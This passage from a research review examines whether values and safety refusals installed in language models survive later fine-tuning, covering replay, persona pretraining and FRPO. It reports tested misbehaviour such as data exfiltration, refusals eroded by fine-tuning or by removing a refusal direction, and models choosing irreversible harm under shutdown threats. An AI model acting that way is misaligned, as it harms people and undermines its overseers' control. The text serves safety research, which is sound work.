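Li and colleagues did not report training their models further, but they released them. In July 2026, de la Fuente and Conmy published a test of two of these models, one trained on conversations alone and the other on documents and then conversations. They gave both models further SFT on generic requests, with answers written by the original Qwen3-32B. They then scored each model by its average rate of two kinds of misbehaviour, labelled murder and exfiltration (leaking data).

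At their worst checkpoints, the model trained on conversations alone had lost 88% of its gain, and the midtrained model had lost 39%. Both models improved on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, so testing only general ability would have made the later training look purely beneficial.

The gap is large, but it comes from one run per model, and how bad a run's worst checkpoint is depends partly on chance. The experiment also had no control model, but that matters less than usual because training the original model on its own answers would probably have changed it little.

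A more serious problem is that the midtrained model was trained on much more text about the value, with 41 million tokens of documents in the scaling experiments by Li and colleagues. A tester could train a third model on a comparable quantity of extra conversations to find out whether the documents had any effect that more conversations wouldn't have had.

These figures also depend on how the later training was done. Both models had been trained with LoRA, and de la Fuente and Conmy continued to train the same small matrices. In a separate comparison, this eroded the behaviour more than training a fresh set of matrices or all the weights. A customer who trains a fresh set might therefore erode the behaviour less.

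The result seems to conflict with the study by Brazilek and Tidmarsh, in which training on documents about animals lost its advantage over training on question–answer pairs after further training on 5,000 ordinary examples. But that study compared documents alone with question–answer pairs alone, whereas here the documents came before examples of the behaviour. The effect of documents may last longer when the model is also trained on such examples, a hypothesis worth testing directly.

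### Mixing in the model's own answers

Installing this value lowered Qwen3-32B's GPQA score from about 70% to 48%, partly because the model often failed to finish with an answer. The training conversations came from Claude Opus, and De la Fuente and Conmy attribute the drop to training on another model's reasoning.

As a remedy, they used replay. They had the original Qwen3-32B answer 2,956 generic requests and shuffled these exchanges into 9,963 conversations about the value. They compared this mixture with training on the value first and on generic answers afterwards.

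| Training | GPQA score | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70% | 40–46% |
| value conversations only | 48% | 2–3% |
| value conversations and the model's own answers, mixed from the start | 69% | 4% |
| value conversations, then the model's own answers | 71% | 41% |

Both orders restored ability, but adding the generic answers afterwards returned misbehaviour to about its original level. The likely reason is that the second run, like ordinary later training, contained no examples of the value, so nothing penalised changes that improved the generic answers but weakened the value. When the two kinds of example are mixed, such a change raises the loss on the value conversations. Training soon reverses it and has to settle on weights that preserve the value while producing good generic answers.

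The mixed result is an average over three training runs. The result for the other order comes from a separate, older run, and the paper gives its murder rate as 35% in one place and 48% in another. Both figures are far above the 5% for mixed training.

When Claude Sonnet, rather than the model itself, wrote the generic answers to the same requests, misbehaviour was only 1%, but the GPQA score stayed low, at 39%. So the model's own answers protected its ability, but the value didn't depend on them.

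A model that has both the value and the ability at the end of installation may still lose the value in a later run. De la Fuente and Conmy report that the value survived better when installation mixed value conversations with generic requests than when it used value conversations alone, but most of these comparisons used a single run. The kind of generic request also made a difference. If the later data resemble the installation mixture, the model has already been trained to keep the value alongside such data, so a tester should include later data of a different kind.

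### Installing values from the start of pretraining

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the idea of early exposure to values. They pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and added comments averaging 53 tokens to about 10% of the documents. Another model, following a constitution, wrote each comment in the first person, responding to the document from the point of view of a well-behaved assistant. Half of the commented text was harmful and half was not.

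The researchers compared models that saw the comments throughout pretraining, only near the end, at both points, or never. All the models then went through the same SFT on 300,000 conversations written in the same voice as the comments.

Models that saw the comments from the start followed the constitution best on a multiple-choice test. On moral dilemmas unlike the training data, they chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the model that saw the comments only near the end. Showing the comments near the end was enough for resistance to jailbreaks.

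The advantage on dilemmas mostly disappeared when the researchers replaced the matching conversations in the SFT data with ordinary answers to the same prompts. A developer who installs values in a base model and leaves the chat training to someone else may therefore lose much of the benefit before any further fine-tuning.

It is also unclear from these results how early a developer has to start. Tice and colleagues found that documents about AI added in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as documents present throughout. Minder and colleagues found a large advantage for starting early, but in their 1.7-billion-parameter models it was only about 4 points on the dilemmas. The two teams used different text and different tests, and either could have caused the difference in their results.

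#### After chemistry training

To test durability, Minder and colleagues fine-tuned every model on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models then scored worse on following the constitution and on the dilemmas, but those trained on the comments from the start still scored best on both.

But a model that scored higher before chemistry training can lose the same share of its gain as the others and still score higher afterwards. The experiment is therefore good evidence that early training leaves a model with better values after chemistry training, but weaker evidence that early training makes those values fade more slowly.

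The size of the losses is also uncertain because the test changed. After the chemistry training, the models could no longer answer with a single letter, so the researchers supplied the opening words of each answer. The changed test is fair for comparing the models with each other, but less fair for comparing them with their earlier scores.

Early training did not protect refusals. On one set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across models, and the early-trained models had no clear advantage. An experiment without later training suggests a similar difference between refusals and other values. When the researchers removed the activation direction associated with refusing, jailbreak resistance collapsed in every model, but the early-trained models kept their lead on the constitution and the dilemmas.

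Replaying 3,000 safety examples from the original SFT alongside the chemistry data brought the success rate of harmful requests back to about 2% and largely restored the other scores. However, this kind of replay works only if the person doing the later training has the value data and wants to use it. The generic answers in the previous experiment were instead added to the value training, which the original developer controls.

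### Training for the worst nearby model

All the methods so far change the data. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead changed the objective of the RL that installs a behaviour. Ordinary RL maximises the reward of the model as it is now. Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO), maximises the lowest reward that any nearby model could have, on the assumption that later training will produce one of those nearby models:

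max over π of { min over Q of E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀) }, subject to E[KL(Q‖π)] ≤ ρ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, y | a prompt and an answer to it |
| r(x, y) | the reward for that answer |
| π | the model in training, as a set of probabilities over answers |
| π₀ | the same model before this training |
| Q | a model that later training might produce from π |
| E | an average over prompts and, for the reward, over answers written by Q |
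| KL | the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' answers |
| β | the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀ |
| ρ | how far later training may move the model, on average over prompts |

No one could try every Q, but the minimum has an exact solution. The worst nearby model shifts probability towards low-reward answers, multiplying the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(−r/λ). Substituting this into the objective, and treating λ as a setting chosen in advance, gives

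J(π) = −Eₓ[ λ ln E_y( e^(−r(x, y)/λ) ) ] − β KL(π‖π₀)

Here Eₓ averages over prompts and E_y over answers written by π, the model in training. A smaller λ makes low-reward answers count more. As λ grows, the first term approaches the average reward, and the method becomes GRPO, the RL algorithm it is based on.

Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8, while another earns 1 for 80% of its answers and 0 for the rest. Ordinary RL treats them as equal. With λ = 0.2, the first term of J is still 0.8 for the consistent model but only 0.32 for the other, because a small shift towards its bad answers would lower its average a lot. FRPO therefore favours models whose answers are consistently good.

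#### Results for refusals and mathematics

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a Mistral model and a Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, using either GRPO or FRPO, and the two methods produced similar safety scores. After SFT on general instructions or school mathematics, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models did. Both groups learned the mathematics about equally well, so the FRPO models didn't keep more of their refusals by learning less.

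The advantage was less clear when the later training was RL for helpfulness. Smaller values of λ preserved more safety but made the models slightly less helpful, and most settings, including ordinary GRPO, lay on the same trade-off curve between safety and helpfulness.

The clearest figures come from an experiment in which researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with each method, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 coding examples.

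| | GRPO | FRPO with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| mathematics, before either training | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| mathematics, after the mathematics training | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| mathematics, after the coding training | 42.3% | 64.5% |
| coding, after the coding training | 62.5% | 62.4% |

FRPO kept 22 points more than GRPO, with almost no loss in coding. Its retained share is (64.5 − 56.6)/(73.0 − 56.6), or 48%. GRPO's share is −87%, because the model finished worse at mathematics than it started. A control model given only the coding training would probably have got worse too, so shares measured against that control could be considerably higher. The results are averages over three coding runs, but they don't measure how much the mathematics training varies from run to run.

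A developer has to choose λ without knowing what the later training will be. Sabbaghi and colleagues derive a rule of thumb, λ ≈ σ/√(2ρ), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward and ρ is the divergence over a whole answer. The λ values it gives agree with those that worked best, but this supports the theory less than it seems to, because the researchers measured divergence per token. The total divergence over an answer of several hundred tokens can be several hundred times larger.

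FRPO also offers no guarantee if someone trains the model beyond ρ, which a person trying to remove its refusals could easily do. It can protect only what the reward measures, so to preserve concern for animals, a developer would need a reward that measures that concern across many situations.

### Whether heavier installation lasts longer

In October 2026, Northen and Wang reported in *Beyond the greenwash* that training a value harder made it less durable, though they tested it against pressure in prompts, not later fine-tuning. They gave three versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model light, medium or heavy training on text about the shared welfare of people, nature and AI. They then gave the models decisions in which one option would do irreversible harm, and added pressure such as a quota or a threat to shut the model down.

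Under the strongest pressure, all three trained versions chose the harmful option much less often than the untrained model, but the rate rose with the amount of training. The untrained model chose it in 77% of cases, compared with 5% after light training, 18% after medium and 32% after heavy.

We can infer little from this about later training, because the test didn't change the weights, and the researchers left survival under fine-tuning to future work. Even the result about prompts is tentative, because there was one training run per version and 22 decisions at each level of pressure. Updating the software that ran the untrained model changed its overall score by 0.054, while the trained versions differed by at most 0.082. The versions also differed in more than amount, since the heaviest had a LoRA rank four times that of the lightest, extra weight on some tokens and additional text about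 repairing harm.

Experiments with later training mostly favour heavier installation, though the answer depends on the measure:

- Sabbaghi and colleagues found that FRPO models kept more safety after fine-tuning if a weaker penalty had let them move further from their starting point, as long as this didn't harm helpfulness.
- In the experiments on the similarity of safety data, 7,700 safety examples gave more durable refusals than any set of 5,000.
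- Ji and colleagues found that models with more value training started higher and then fell faster.
- Huang and colleagues found that a longer first round made a value quicker to relearn, even after its score had returned to the starting level.

These findings are compatible because a heavily trained model can lose more points than a lightly trained one and still finish with a higher score. It can also lose the behaviour and still relearn it sooner.

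"Heavier" can also mean more distinct examples, more passes over the same examples, or larger changes to the weights, and these may have different effects. A tester could install the value in three models using 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 different documents, and in a fourth using 4,000 documents repeated four times. The last two models would be trained on the same total number of documents, so comparing them after identical later training would show whether variety affects how well the value survives.

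### The methods compared

| Method | Evidence | Size of effect | Conditions these experiments leave untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| target data mixed into pretraining | Feng and colleagues; small models, later SFT | better retention at equal new-task loss in all four 135M settings, but no clear gain in one 1B setting | values scored by behaviour; later RL |
| documents about the value, then examples | de la Fuente and Conmy; two released 32B models, harmless SFT | 39% of the gain lost at worst, against 88% without documents | repeated runs; an equal amount of text; later RL; harmful data |
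| the model's own answers mixed into the value training | de la Fuente and Conmy; three runs | 4% misbehaviour, against 41% when the answers came afterwards | repeated runs of separate later training; later RL |
| first-person comments throughout pretraining | Minder and colleagues; 3B models, chemistry SFT | still ahead on values, with no clear protection for refusals | whether a smaller share is lost; later RL; larger models |
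| value data replayed in the later training | Minder and colleagues; 5% safety examples | success of harmful requests back to about 2%, from 20–60% | later trainers who lack the data or don't want to use it |
| FRPO | Sabbaghi and colleagues; 7B models, later SFT and RL | 64.5% in mathematics after coding training, against 42.3%; more refusals kept after SFT | values broader than refusal; deliberate removal |
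| heavier installation | Sabbaghi and colleagues for later training; Northen and Wang for prompts only | more safety kept after fine-tuning; less resistance to pressure in prompts | amount varied alone, with the same later training |
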